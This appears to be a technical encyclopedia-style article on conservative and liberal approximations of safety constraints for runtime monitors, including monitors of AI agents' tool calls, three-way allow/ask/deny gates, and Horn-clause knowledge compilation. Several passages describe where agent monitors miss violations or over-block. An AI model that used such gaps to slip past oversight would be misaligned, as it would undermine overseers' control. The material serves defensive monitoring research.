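# Sound but incomplete compiled approximations of safety constraints for runtime monitors

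## What a runtime monitor checks and how a constraint is approximated

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a running system and gives a verdict on its behaviour so far or on its next action. The rule it enforces is the constraint, or specification, and the finite sequence of states or events it has observed is the trace. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, contrasts monitoring with model checking, which explores every execution of a model before the real system runs. A monitor judges only the current execution, which is much less work, but its verdict has to arrive in time to be useful, and many constraints are too complex to check that quickly. The usual remedy is to replace the constraint with a simpler rule that errs in one known direction, either blocking some acceptable actions (false refusals) or permitting some forbidden ones (missed violations).

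*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes a monitor of this kind built at Google DeepMind. In the paper's running example, an AI agent (a language model that runs commands for a user) redacts one company file, merges it with a second file and emails the merged file to an outside vendor. Suppose the rule is to block the email if the probability that it leaks sensitive data is at least 0.3. A classifier gives the first file a 0.9 probability of being sensitive and the second a 0.2 probability, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. Nobody knows how these events correlate, so the monitor needs the highest leak probability that any correlation would allow.

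In this small case, the monitor can compute the bound in two steps. First, sensitive data survives redaction with probability at most 0.1, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1. Then, if that never happens when the second file is sensitive, the two probabilities add up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the monitor blocks the email. If the monitor assumed independence instead, it would get 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272 and allow the email.

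The exact calculation needs a variable for every joint state of the facts involved, or $2^n$ variables for $n$ facts. That is 64 here, but a long session would have too many to solve for. The monitor therefore solves a smaller problem that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues prove that the answer to this smaller problem never falls below the exact worst case. So the monitor never permits an action that the exact calculation would block, though it may block one that the exact calculation would permit.

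On two sets of agent tasks, solving the smaller problem took an average of 221 and 303 milliseconds. Praline, an earlier tool that searches for a nearly exact bound, took 1,015 and 7,227 milliseconds and sometimes hit the 15-second limit. Across three risk thresholds, the new monitor blocked everything the exact calculation would have blocked, and at least 98.3% of its blocks agreed with that calculation. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the input probabilities at random and left out the larger tasks because they could not compute the exact answer for them. The figures therefore describe the approximation on small cases and do not measure how often real files leak.

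### Why an exact check can take too long

A monitor can usually check a rule easily when it observes the full state. For example, comparing a measured speed with a speed limit takes one operation. Checking is harder when the rule depends on something the monitor can't observe.

In *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) consider an aircraft on final approach to a runway that a maintenance vehicle may be about to cross. A sensor reports the vehicle's position with some error, and the monitor has to work out the risk of landing from a sequence of these readings. The model of the vehicle combines chance with free choices that have no probabilities. The monitor could track a set of possible states if there were only free choices, or a single probability distribution if there were only chance. With both, it has to track a set of distributions, and its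 memory use can grow exponentially. Junges and colleagues avoid this with a polynomial-time method that recasts the task as a question about conditional probabilities. Both methods take the highest risk over all the free choices.

A monitor sometimes has to look ahead even when a rule mentions only the present. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) gives the example "keep at least 1ft distance to other cars". A monitor that checks only the current distance against this limit raises its alarm when the collision is already inevitable. It has to check the stopping distance instead, which depends on speed and other factors. In general, the monitor has to determine whether some continuation of the trace breaks the rule. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) proves that no algorithm can do this for every rule once rules can relate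 a number's value at one step to its value at the next.

Long histories can also make rules harder to monitor. A monitor of fixed size can check any rule in linear temporal logic, a standard language for rules about the order of events. But *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) shows that for some rules that range over data, such as every user or every file, any monitor's memory must grow with the trace. In the Google DeepMind monitor, the worst-case bound can rise to 1.0 as an agent merges more files, even when every initial probability is tiny. From then on, the monitor blocks every file the agent tries to send.

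### The sets L, S and U

Let $S$ be the set of behaviours that the constraint allows. A conservative approximation $L$ allows only behaviours in $S$, though not all of them. A liberal approximation $U$ allows everything in $S$ and some other behaviours too:

$$L \subseteq S \subseteq U.$$

The behaviours in $U$ but outside $L$ form the gap.

Every action in $L$ is in $S$, so a permission based on $L$ is never wrong, and every action outside $U$ is outside $S$, so an alarm based on $U$ is never wrong. $L$ is therefore sound for permissions and $U$ is sound for alarms. In *A Foundation for Runtime Monitoring*, Francalanza, Aceto and colleagues define soundness and completeness separately for acceptances and rejections. A monitor is complete for a verdict if it gives that verdict in every case where it would be correct. Neither approximation is complete, because some acceptable actions lie outside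 $L$ and get no certain permission, and some violations lie inside $U$ and set off no alarm.

A monitor can be sound for one verdict and unsound for the other. Relative to the exact calculation, the Google DeepMind monitor has only an $L$, and it blocks everything else. Its permissions are therefore sound, but a block does not prove whether the action satisfies the constraint.

Soundness alone is also very easy to achieve, since a monitor can avoid wrong permissions by blocking everything, or false alarms by permitting everything. An approximation is worth having when its gap from the exact constraint is small and its test is fast.

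*Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) shows how small the gap can be for monitors that see only a finite part of a behaviour. Under mild assumptions, every constraint has a best conservative approximation among the properties that finite observation can confirm, and a best liberal one among the properties that finite observation can refute. The first gives exactly the positive verdicts that an ideal monitor of the original constraint could give, and the second gives exactly the negative ones. Even the ideal monitor stays inconclusive on some traces, so replacing $S$ with this pair loses no verdict that a monitor could have reached. But the best pair may be slow to check. To save time, practical systems usually use coarser approximations, such as Horn approximations, which approximate a logical theory using only rules of one simple form. The coarser approximations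 introduce avoidable errors.

### Over-estimating worlds and over-estimating behaviours

"Over-approximation" is a confusing word in this field, because it can make a monitor stricter or laxer depending on what the set contains.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) uses the Simplex architecture, in which an unverified controller drives a robot and a verified backup takes over when necessary. The monitor lets the unverified controller continue as long as the backup could recover from the next state. If the monitor overestimates the set of recoverable states, it will permit a state from which the backup cannot recover, whereas underestimating the set only makes it switch to the backup too early.

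The monitor in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes the positions a vehicle could reach in the next moments and switches to a safe controller if any of them touch an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable positions. Overestimating these sets causes unnecessary switches but does not hide collisions. Each set contains possible states of the world, and the monitor permits an action only if it is acceptable in all of them.

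In symbols, let $W$ be the set of worlds that the monitor considers possible, with the real one among them. Then

$$L(W) = \{a : a \text{ is acceptable in every } w \in W\}, \qquad U(W) = \{a : a \text{ is acceptable in some } w \in W\}.$$

Adding worlds to $W$ can only shrink $L(W)$ and enlarge $U(W)$, so the gap between them may widen, but both verdicts stay sound. Adding behaviours directly to $L$ can make the verdict based on $L$ unsound, because they may lie outside $S$.

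The Google DeepMind bound is conservative for the same reason. Its smaller problem allows combinations of pairwise probabilities that no real distribution could produce, so the maximum can be too high but never too low. The independence assumption instead rules out every world except one, and in the email example it ruled out the world that mattered.

### Compile-time cost and run-time cost

Compilation turns a constraint into a form that a monitor can check quickly many times, and it is done once, before deployment. If compilation takes $C$ units of computation and each check takes $c$, then the average over $N$ checks is $C/N + c$ per check. A large $C$ is tolerable when $N$ is large. Compilation must be repeated whenever the rule or the model changes.

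Jäger and colleagues describe a trade-off between precision and computation time in vehicle monitors. Computing reachable states during operation gives a tight answer, because the monitor considers only the present situation, but it is hard to guarantee that the computation will finish within a control period. A fixed ellipsoid of recoverable states, computed in advance, takes very little computation to test but leaves out much of the region from which the backup could recover. In their own design, they compute a separate recoverable region for each range of path curvature before deployment. While the robot drives, the monitor looks up which ranges the path ahead may touch and intersects the corresponding regions, so more possible curvatures mean a smaller result. The decision step takes 0.028 milliseconds on average. The worst case matters more for a system with a deadline, and it is 4.13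 milliseconds, under a tenth of the control period.

The Google DeepMind monitor does more of its computation at run time. The policy and the effect of each command are fixed in advance, but the monitor solves a new optimisation problem at every check, so checks take longer as the history grows. On a set of larger tasks from cryptographic software, it averaged 1,927 milliseconds, slower than Praline.

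### The three-way gate and the price of the gap

A monitor with both approximations can act as a three-way gate that permits inside $L$, blocks outside $U$, and handles the gap between them separately. In the gap it can refuse, permit, or run a slower check, such as an exact solver or a human review. The idea comes from Y. Y. Yao's theory of three-way decisions. The University of Regina's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describe the theory's three regions as acceptance, rejection and deferral, with boundaries computed from the costs of each decision. Software for AI agents already uses this design; for example, the permission function in *Agentao* (2026) returns allow, prompt or deny for each proposed tool call. A shield, which also replaces or removes a learning agent's unsafe actions, has the same three options in its gap.

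Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are violations. $L$ permits 9,000 actions, all acceptable, and $U$ blocks 60, all violations. The remaining 940 actions fall in the gap, where 40 are violations and 900 are acceptable.

| Treatment of the gap | False refusals | Missed violations | Slow checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Permit everything | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Check everything exactly | 0 | 0 | 940 |

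Refusing and permitting are equally harmful when 40 missed violations do as much harm as 900 false refusals, which makes one missed violation 22.5 times as harmful as one false refusal. The gate should refuse if the ratio is higher than that and permit if it is lower.

For the general rule, let the gap hold $g$ actions, a share $q$ of them violations. Let $r$ be the cost of a false refusal, $m$ the cost of a missed violation and $k$ the cost of one slow check. Per action in the gap, refusing costs $(1-q)r$, permitting costs $qm$ and an exact check costs $k$. Refusing beats permitting when

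$$\frac{m}{r} > \frac{1-q}{q},$$

and checking beats both when

$$k < \min\{\,qm,\ (1-q)r\,\}.$$

In the example, the share of actions in the gap that are violations is $q = 40/940$, or about 4.3%. If a missed violation is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, refusing every action in the gap gives a loss of $900r$ and permitting them all gives a loss of $4{,}000r$, so the slow check is worth running if it adds a loss of less than about $0.96r$ per action. If a missed violation is 5 times as bad, the loss from permitting falls to $200r$ and the threshold for the check falls to about $0.21r$. The break-even ratio depends on $q$, not on the share of violations among all actions, which is 1% here and would put the ratio at 99.

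A better $L$ also changes the answer. Suppose more work before deployment lets $L$ permit 9,600 actions instead of 9,000. The gap then holds 300 acceptable actions and the same 40 violations, and the break-even ratio drops to 7.5. Refusing the gap becomes the right policy for many more applications because it blocks fewer acceptable actions.

Slow checks also make mistakes. If the check passes a share $\mu$ of the violations and rejects a share $\rho$ of the acceptable actions, its expected loss per action rises to $k + q\mu m + (1-q)\rho r$. When the slow check is a person, $\mu$ probably depends on how often the monitor sends them actions to review. Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn about approval fatigue for this reason.

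If the monitor has a violation probability $p$ for each action, it can apply the cost rule to each action separately. When the exact check's cost $k$ is low enough for the check to be worth using, the monitor permits the action if $p < k/m$, refuses it if $p > 1 - k/r$, and runs the check for values in between. These are Yao's thresholds for the case where a check costs the same whatever its result. The *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) applies similar thresholds to a credit application, which is rejected if the probability that the applicant is safe is at most 0.286 and reviewed manually if it is between 0.286 and 0.947.

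*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the theory to robots that take instructions through a language model. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. Asking a question has a penalty of 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, refuses when that probability is below 2/5, and otherwise asks.

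Such a gate gives up soundness in exchange for fewer interruptions. Its "execute" region is not an $L$, because it includes instructions with up to a 1 in 19 chance of being unsafe. In Derner's tests the gate executed none of 142 unsafe instructions. This result is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%, and no theorem rules out such failures.

### What the guarantees are relative to

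Every statement that $L \subseteq S$ depends on a model of the system. The Google DeepMind proof assumes that the tools' failure rates are known and that an attacker cannot influence them. It also needs a correct description of what each command does to data. Commands that run other commands are harder to describe than commands that copy a file, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues had to model them by hand. Scripts that an agent writes itself are harder still, because nobody can describe them in advance. Jäger and colleagues found that looking one step ahead was enough to keep a robot safe in a simulation that used the same equations as their proofs. When they used a more realistic simulator, which added effects that the equations left out, they had to determine again how far ahead the monitor should look.

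Every guarantee also depends on how the constraint was translated into a formal property. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues distinguish a property, which is a set of traces, from a specification, which is the text that describes it. They point out that an English text may not determine which set it describes, so someone has to choose the set before proving anything about the monitor.

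The monitor in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's tool calls against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The paper proves that every call the monitor allows satisfies the formal policy, but the proofs do not cover the translation from English into Lean. A language model drafted the rules from customer-service policies in English, and people corrected them by hand. Two of the rules were stricter than the English policy, and they accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that the monitor stopped in one benchmark. Cases where the rules are too lenient are harder to count. A language model that judged the agents' conduct against the English policy objected to 6.5% of the episodes in which the monitor was running and giving the agent feedback, even though the monitor had allowed every call that ran. Sankar and colleagues audited those objections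 and found that some were the judge's mistakes, while others concerned requirements missing from the formal rules.

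## Horn approximations of logical rules

Bart Selman and Henry Kautz, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, devised the first systematic scheme for bounding a set of rules from above and below. *Knowledge Compilation Using Horn Approximations* (Selman and Kautz, 1991) introduced it, and *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation* (Kautz and Selman, 1996) gave the full account in the Journal of the ACM.

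Selman and Kautz were working on knowledge bases rather than monitors. A knowledge base is a set of logical statements that a program consults to answer questions. No known method quickly decides, for every such set, whether a given statement follows from it. Other researchers had restricted the language in which people could write the statements, or had stopped the reasoning after a fixed number of steps. Selman and Kautz left the language unrestricted and compiled the knowledge base into two simpler theories, one stricter than the original and one laxer.

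### Clauses and the two bounds

A propositional variable stands for a statement that is either true or false, such as "the file has a backup". A literal is a variable (a positive literal) or its negation (a negative literal), and a clause is a list of literals joined by "or". A theory is a set of clauses that must all hold.

A Horn clause has at most one positive literal. For example, $\neg p \lor \neg q \lor r$ means "if $p$ and $q$, then $r$", and $\neg p \lor \neg q$ means that $p$ and $q$ never hold together. A Horn clause can't express a conclusion with alternatives, such as "if $p$, then $q$ or $r$", so a program working with Horn clauses never has to reason by cases. It starts from the known facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, and stops when no rule adds a new fact. This takes time proportional to the combined length of the theory and the question.

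A truth assignment gives every variable a value, and $S$ is now the set of assignments that satisfy the original theory. A Horn lower bound is a Horn theory whose satisfying assignments $L$ all lie in $S$, and a Horn upper bound is one whose satisfying assignments $U$ include all of $S$, so again $L \subseteq S \subseteq U$. The names are easy to misread, as Kautz and Selman warn, because "lower" refers to the number of assignments. The lower bound is therefore the logically stronger theory and the stricter rule.

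A lower bound is a greatest lower bound if no Horn theory inside $S$ allows everything it allows and more. An upper bound is the least upper bound if no Horn theory fits more tightly around $S$. The conjunction of two Horn upper bounds is also a Horn upper bound, so each theory has exactly one least upper bound, up to logical equivalence. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Large Language Models* (2023) calls this bound the Horn envelope and uses it to extract rules from language models. A theory can have exponentially many greatest lower bounds.

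### The deletion rule

Take the rule that a deletion needs a backup or an approval. With $D$ for "the agent deletes the file", $B$ for "the file has a backup" and $A$ for "someone approved the deletion", the rule is

$$\neg D \lor B \lor A.$$

The rule $\neg D \lor B \lor A$, "a deletion needs a backup or an approval", has two positive literals, so it is not Horn. It allows 7 of the 8 truth assignments and excludes only a deletion with neither backup nor approval. Removing $A$ leaves the Horn clause $\neg D \lor B$, "a deletion needs a backup", which is a greatest lower bound. The least upper bound is the empty theory, which forbids nothing.

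| Situation | Assignments | Full rule | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 4 | allows | allows | allows |
| Deletion with a backup | 2 | allows | allows | allows |
| Deletion with approval only | 1 | allows | refuses | allows |
| Deletion with neither | 1 | refuses | refuses | allows |

So the lower bound allows 6 assignments and makes one false refusal, while the upper bound allows all 8 and misses one violation.

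No Horn theory does better, for a reason that Kautz, Kearns and Selman (1994), in *Horn Approximations of Empirical Data*, set out. Take any two assignments that a Horn theory allows, and keep as true only what is true in both. The Horn theory must allow the result as well. Here, a deletion with only a backup and a deletion with only an approval have just the deletion in common, and a deletion with neither safeguard is the violation. A lower bound therefore has to give up one of the two acceptable cases, and an upper bound has to let the violation in. ("A deletion needs an approval" is the other greatest lower bound. It gives up the other case.)

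These errors depend on the choice of vocabulary. If $N$ stands for "the file has no backup", the rule becomes $\neg D \lor \neg N \lor A$, which is Horn and exact. Renaming can always make a single clause Horn, but in a larger theory, a renaming that makes one clause Horn may make another non-Horn. *Horn Upper Bounds and Renaming* builds renaming into the computation of the upper bound, which improved both the speed and the quality of the approximation on random theories.

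### Computing a lower bound

The lower-bound algorithm strengthens clauses. We can illustrate this by adding a second rule, "an approval needs a backup", or $\neg A \lor B$. The two rules together allow 5 of the 8 assignments.

1. In each non-Horn clause, strike out all positive literals but one. Horn clauses stay as they are. The deletion rule can become $\neg D \lor A$ or $\neg D \lor B$.
2. Take one combination of strengthened clauses as the current bound. Starting with approval gives $\{\neg D \lor A,\ \neg A \lor B\}$, which allows 4 assignments.
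3. Go through the other combinations. Whenever the current bound implies a new combination, the new one allows at least as much, so it becomes the current bound. Here $\{\neg D \lor B,\ \neg A \lor B\}$ follows from the current bound (a deletion needs an approval, which needs a backup), and it allows 5 assignments.
4. When no combination remains, remove redundant clauses and return the current bound.

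In this example the result happens to be exact. Removing literals only makes a clause stricter, so every combination is a valid lower bound and the process can stop at any point. Stopping after step 2 would have caused one false refusal and no missed violations.

The result is never longer than the original theory, but finding it can take a long time. Thirty clauses with two positive literals each give $2^{30}$ combinations, about a billion.

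A Horn lower bound is called "greatest" if it cannot be extended, but it may still be tiny. Schachte, Søndergaard and colleagues (2010), in *Information loss in knowledge compilation*, relay an example by Zanuttini with 13 variables that allows 1,026 assignments. One of its greatest Horn lower bounds allows 1,024 of them, and another allows exactly one. A monitor built on the second would be sound but useless. Gogic, Papadimitriou and Sideri, in *Incremental Recompilation of Knowledge*, report that finding the bound with the most assignments is NP-complete, and that getting within a constant factor of the maximum is just as hard.

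A monitor can avoid the choice by keeping several lower bounds and permitting whatever any of them permits. Kautz and Selman prove that all the greatest lower bounds together are equivalent to the original theory. For the deletion rule on its own, two bounds are enough to permit all 7 acceptable assignments. In general, there may be far too many bounds to store.

### Computing the upper bound

The upper bound comes from resolution, a rule for combining two clauses. If one clause contains $p$ and another contains $\neg p$, the rule joins their remaining literals with "or" to form a new clause. The new clause must hold when both originals do, since $p$ is either true or false.

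The algorithm first sorts the clauses into a Horn set and a non-Horn set. It then repeatedly resolves a non-Horn clause with any other clause. If an existing clause already implies the result, the algorithm discards it. Otherwise, it adds the result to the matching set and deletes any clauses that the result makes redundant. When no pair yields a clause to add, the Horn set is the least upper bound.

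With the two rules above, resolving $\neg D \lor B \lor A$ with $\neg A \lor B$ gives $\neg D \lor B$. This clause is Horn and makes the deletion rule redundant, so no non-Horn clauses remain and the algorithm returns $\{\neg A \lor B,\ \neg D \lor B\}$, which is again exact. The deletion rule alone had an empty upper bound, but resolving it with the other rule produces a Horn clause that catches the violation.

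Stopping resolution early is also safe here, because every clause it produces follows from the original theory and therefore holds for every assignment in $S$. The Horn clauses found so far may allow some unacceptable assignments, but they never exclude an acceptable one.

The algorithm doesn't resolve Horn clauses with each other, because the fast query procedure can draw the resulting conclusions anyway and there can be exponentially many of them. Kautz and Selman credit del Val with the full proof that skipping these resolutions loses nothing. Del Val's *An Analysis of Approximate Knowledge Compilation* also extends the method to target languages other than Horn.

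Kautz and Selman take advantage of early stopping in their patent, *Optimization of information bases*. Their compiler runs as a low-priority process while the system is already answering questions, and each improved bound replaces the last.

### Answering a query from the bounds

Suppose a program wants to know whether a statement $\alpha$ follows from the theory.

1. If $\alpha$ follows from the upper bound, the answer is yes. It holds throughout $U$, and $S$ lies inside $U$.
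2. If $\alpha$ does not follow from the lower bound, the answer is no. It fails somewhere in $L$, and that assignment is also in $S$.
3. Otherwise the program answers "don't know", or it goes back to the original theory and runs a general prover.

With the fallback, the system loses no answers. Both quick tests take linear time, and $\alpha$ doesn't have to be Horn.

A monitor can use the same procedure to check whether the rules imply that the facts of a proposed action can't hold together, and block the action if they do. For an approved deletion with no backup, neither bound settles the question, because the empty upper bound implies nothing and the lower bound implies that the combination is forbidden. The monitor then checks the original rule, which permits the deletion. A deletion with neither approval nor a backup also goes to the original rule, which blocks it. These two assignments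 are the gap of the three-way gate, and the bounds settle the other six without the slow check.

A rule this small does not need compilation. A monitor that has a value for every variable can test each original clause directly, which is fast for any number of clauses. Compilation saves time when some values are missing and the monitor has to work out what many clauses imply together. A "no" then means only that some way of filling in the missing values would satisfy the rules. If an action must be acceptable whatever the missing values are, the theory should describe the possible worlds and the query should be "this action is acceptable". The upper bound then gives sound permissions, because it overestimates the set of possible worlds, not the set of acceptable behaviours.

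The upper bound also answers every Horn query exactly. In a monitor's query, each variable known to be true becomes a negative literal and each variable known to be false becomes a positive one. So the upper bound can miss a violation only if at least two variables are known to be false, as in a deletion with no backup and no approval. Rules about missing safeguards often involve such cases, which is a good reason to define variables that are true when a safeguard is absent.

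### The experiment on hard random theories

Random theories are mostly easy to reason with, because they have either so many clauses that no assignment satisfies them or so few that almost any assignment does. The hard ones lie in between, at about 4.3 clauses per variable when each clause has three literals. Kautz and Selman generated 40 theories at this ratio, ten for each of four sizes.

They compiled each theory into bounds even simpler than Horn theories, namely lists of single literals, or unit clauses. This let them calculate exactly how many random queries the bounds would answer. With $n$ variables, $u$ literals in the upper bound and $l$ in the lower bound, a random two-literal query gets a quick "yes" or "no" with probability

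$$P = f(u) + 1 - f(l), \qquad f(k) = \frac{k}{n} - \frac{k(k-1)}{4n(n-1)},$$

where $f(k)$ is the chance that a list of $k$ literals contains at least one of the two in the query. At 200 variables the upper bound had 132 literals and the lower bound 188, which gives 55% quick "yes" answers and 28% quick "no" answers.

| Variables | Two-literal queries answered | Three-literal queries answered | 1,000 two-literal queries, bounds plus prover | Same queries, prover alone |
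|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 85% | 88% | 51 s | 258 s |
| 100 | 76% | 79% | 54 s | 368 s |
| 150 | 66% | 66% | 61 s | 1,286 s |
| 200 | 83% | 85% | 55 s | 12,962 s |

Both timing columns cover all 1,000 queries because the prover handled those the bounds could not decide. Full Horn bounds are tighter than lists of literals, so they would leave fewer queries undecided.

The speed-up at 200 variables is larger than the coverage explains. The bounds left about 170 of the 1,000 queries to the prover, which would have taken some 2,200 seconds at its average of 13 seconds each, but the whole batch took 55 seconds. The bounds had therefore answered the queries that take the prover longest, not just the easy ones.

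At 200 variables, compilation took about 65 minutes, which brought the total time to 3,955 seconds, compared with 12,962 without compilation. It saved time overall after roughly 300 queries. At 75 variables, compilation took about 6 minutes and needed around 1,700 queries to save time, so it was slower overall for a batch of 1,000. These times were measured on a 100 MHz workstation. A current solver needs a fraction of a second for a random theory of 200 variables, so the method would be worthwhile today only for much larger theories.

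### What random theories cannot show about safety rules

The 66 to 88% figures are encouraging, but they describe highly restrictive theories. Schachte and colleagues generated 100 random theories at the same hard ratio, with 24 variables each, and found that 75 had fewer than three satisfying assignments, which leaves little for an approximation to get wrong. Safety rules normally allow most behaviour. The deletion rule, for example, allows 7 assignments out of 8. Schachte and colleagues found that accuracy depends heavily on how restrictive the theory is, with less restrictive theories losing more, and hardly at all on the number of variables.

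*Horn Upper Bounds and Renaming* describes a "Horn bump", where the size and errors of the upper bound peak at an intermediate ratio of clauses to variables, below the threshold at which random theories stop being satisfiable. Kautz and Selman missed the peak because they tested near that threshold.

The quality of a Horn approximation depends on the structure of the rules as well as their restrictiveness. Schachte and colleagues compared Horn upper bounds with reverse-Horn ones, which use clauses with at most one *negative* literal. The two kinds perform almost identically on random theories, as symmetry would suggest, but differ sharply on encodings of real puzzles. For colouring a map of seven US states, the Horn bound preserved every three-literal consequence that the tests sampled, and the reverse-Horn bound lost every one. For placing five queens on a chessboard, the Horn bound lost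 4.2% and the reverse-Horn bound lost 81.6%. Schachte and colleagues suspect that people prefer to write rules with a single conclusion, which suits Horn clauses. If so, Horn bounds may work better on hand-written safety rules than on random ones, although tests on random theories cannot show this.

Horn approximations can also do much worse. Suppose a plant has ten safeguards and at most one may be off at any time. Written as clauses, the rule requires at least one safeguard in every pair to be on, which allows 11 of the 1,024 possible assignments. Schachte and colleagues show that the Horn upper bound of such a theory contains no clauses, so a monitor using it would allow all 1,024 and never raise an alarm. They found almost no loss on random functions with about as few satisfying assignments. For the safeguard rule, the reverse-Horn bound is exact, and so is the Horn bound if each variable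 records that a safeguard is off.

Keeping both kinds of upper bound is a low-overhead precaution. Any three-literal clause has at most one positive literal or at most one negative literal, so it belongs to at least one of the two classes. Schachte and colleagues prove that the two bounds together are enough to answer every three-literal query exactly, without a lower bound. This would have covered all of Kautz and Selman's two- and three-literal test queries. On six-literal queries about the structured problems, the pair lost at most 2.3% of the consequences.

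Kautz and Selman (1994), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Knowledge Compilation by Theory Approximation*, also tested planning problems written as logic, which have real structure. However, none of these experiments used safety policies. The share of actions in the gap depends on both the policy and the actions proposed, so measuring how a Horn monitor performs on a safety policy would require compiling that policy and replaying actions that a real system proposes.

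### How long the upper bound can get

A greatest lower bound is never longer than the original theory, but the least upper bound can be exponentially longer. Kautz and Selman give an example with four clauses. Anyone who is a computer scientist, a philosopher and a psychologist is a cognitive scientist. A reader of McCarthy is a computer scientist or a cognitive scientist, a reader of Dennett is a philosopher or a cognitive scientist, and a reader of Kosslyn is a psychologist or a cognitive scientist.

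Resolution can replace each profession in the first clause with the matching reading habit. Each of the three places can hold either one, so the upper bound has $2^3 = 8$ Horn clauses. Kautz and Selman prove that no smaller set of clauses is equivalent. With 20 professions, the upper bound would have over a million.

Adding new symbols fixes this case. A "computer science buff" is someone who is a computer scientist or reads McCarthy, and the other buffs are defined likewise. The upper bound then needs one clause for the rule that anyone who is all three kinds of buff is a cognitive scientist, plus two clauses per buff. With 20 professions, it needs 41 clauses.

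New symbols don't always help. Kautz and Selman prove that unless NP lies in non-uniform P, some least upper bounds have no compact form from which Horn queries can be answered in polynomial time. NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as satisfiability. Non-uniform P contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial-size circuit for each input length, however hard those circuits are to find. This class suits compilation because the work of finding a compact form also happens before deployment and has no time limit.

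The proof builds a single theory that encodes every satisfiability problem made of three-literal clauses over $n$ variables. It adds a separate switch variable to each possible clause, as in $x \lor y \lor z \lor \neg c$, so that setting $c$ to true enforces $x \lor y \lor z$. Each problem then corresponds to a set of switches, and it has no solution exactly when the theory implies that those switches can't all be true. This implied statement is a clause with only negative literals, so it is Horn, and the upper bound implies it exactly when the theory does. The theory has only about $n^3$ clauses, so a compact form of its upper bound that could be queried quickly would solve every such problem in polynomial time.

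Most researchers believe that NP does not lie in non-uniform P, but no one has proved it. Recent results come close but do not settle the question. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reports that OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that the proof, which OpenAI also released in Lean, does not make P equal to NP. Kautz and Selman's theorem depends only on what takes polynomial time. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes November's proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that specialists have long regarded as a warm-up for it.

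When the best upper bound is too long, a system has to use a weaker one. It can stop the algorithm early, or limit each Horn clause to $k$ literals, which keeps the bound's size polynomial in the number of variables. Kautz, Kearns and Selman show that some theories have a good Horn approximation but only very loose ones with short clauses.

Rules also change after compilation. If a new Horn clause tightens them, it can simply be added to both bounds, which stay valid because the clause removes the same assignments from $L$, $S$ and $U$. If a rule is relaxed, the old lower bound stays sound, but $S$ may now contain assignments outside the old $U$, and the monitor would raise false alarms on them until someone recompiled it. If a new rule contradicts the old ones, Gogic and colleagues update each bound separately and approximate the results again, which takes linear time when the new rule is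 a single Horn clause. Under some definitions of an update, though, the new lower bound may not imply the new upper bound, and then the two can't bound any theory.

### Approximation with an error budget

Horn theories can't express every rule, so Kautz and Selman looked for the best Horn approximation and accepted whatever error it had. Logic circuits in d-DNNF form can express any rule exactly if they have enough gates, so in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation*, de Colnet and Mengel (2020) ask how many gates an approximation needs for a given error. These circuits also make it easy to count satisfying assignments, which probability calculations require.

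The answer depends on how one measures error. A *weak* $\varepsilon$-approximation disagrees with the rule on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all assignments. This is a poor standard for restrictive rules. In the plant with ten safeguards, a monitor that blocks everything is wrong on 11 of 1,024 assignments (1.1%), but those 11 are all the acceptable ones. The number of errors in a *strong* $\varepsilon$-approximation is at most $\varepsilon$ times the number of acceptable assignments. The monitor that blocks everything has an error of 100% by that measure.

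De Colnet and Mengel prove that for some rules even a very loose strong approximation needs an exponentially large circuit. Their rules accept the strings of $n$ bits that pass a fixed list of parity checks. For any $\varepsilon$ below 1, the circuit needs at least about

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,2^{n/100}}{4}$$

gates. Unlike Kautz and Selman's theorem, this one rests on no unproved assumption. It allows errors in both directions, so it covers one-sided approximations too. A conservative circuit that permits just 1% of the acceptable strings is a strong approximation with $\varepsilon = 0.99$, and with 5,000 bits it would need almost three trillion gates. With 1,000 bits the formula gives fewer than three, so the theorem has no practical force at that size.

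Despite the theorem, these rules are easy to monitor when all the bits are available, because a program can run the parity checks. It is harder to put the rules in a form that also supports counting, which a monitor needs to compute the probability of a violation from incomplete information.

Some useful rules do have small approximations. De Colnet and Mengel cite earlier work on knapsack constraints, which cap a weighted sum. Some of these constraints need exponentially large decision diagrams (another kind of compiled circuit) to represent exactly, but all of them have strong approximations of size polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

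Compilers have since returned to computing both lower and upper bounds. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) describes a method by Dierckx and colleagues that lists satisfying assignments up to a fixed budget and derives a lower-bound and an upper-bound d-DNNF circuit from them, so that the exact probability provably lies between the two results. *d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026) compiles formulas that mix logic with other constraints, such as arithmetic, and justifies slow compilation as in 1991, by spreading the compilation time over many computationally demanding queries.

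## Monitors compiled from temporal logic

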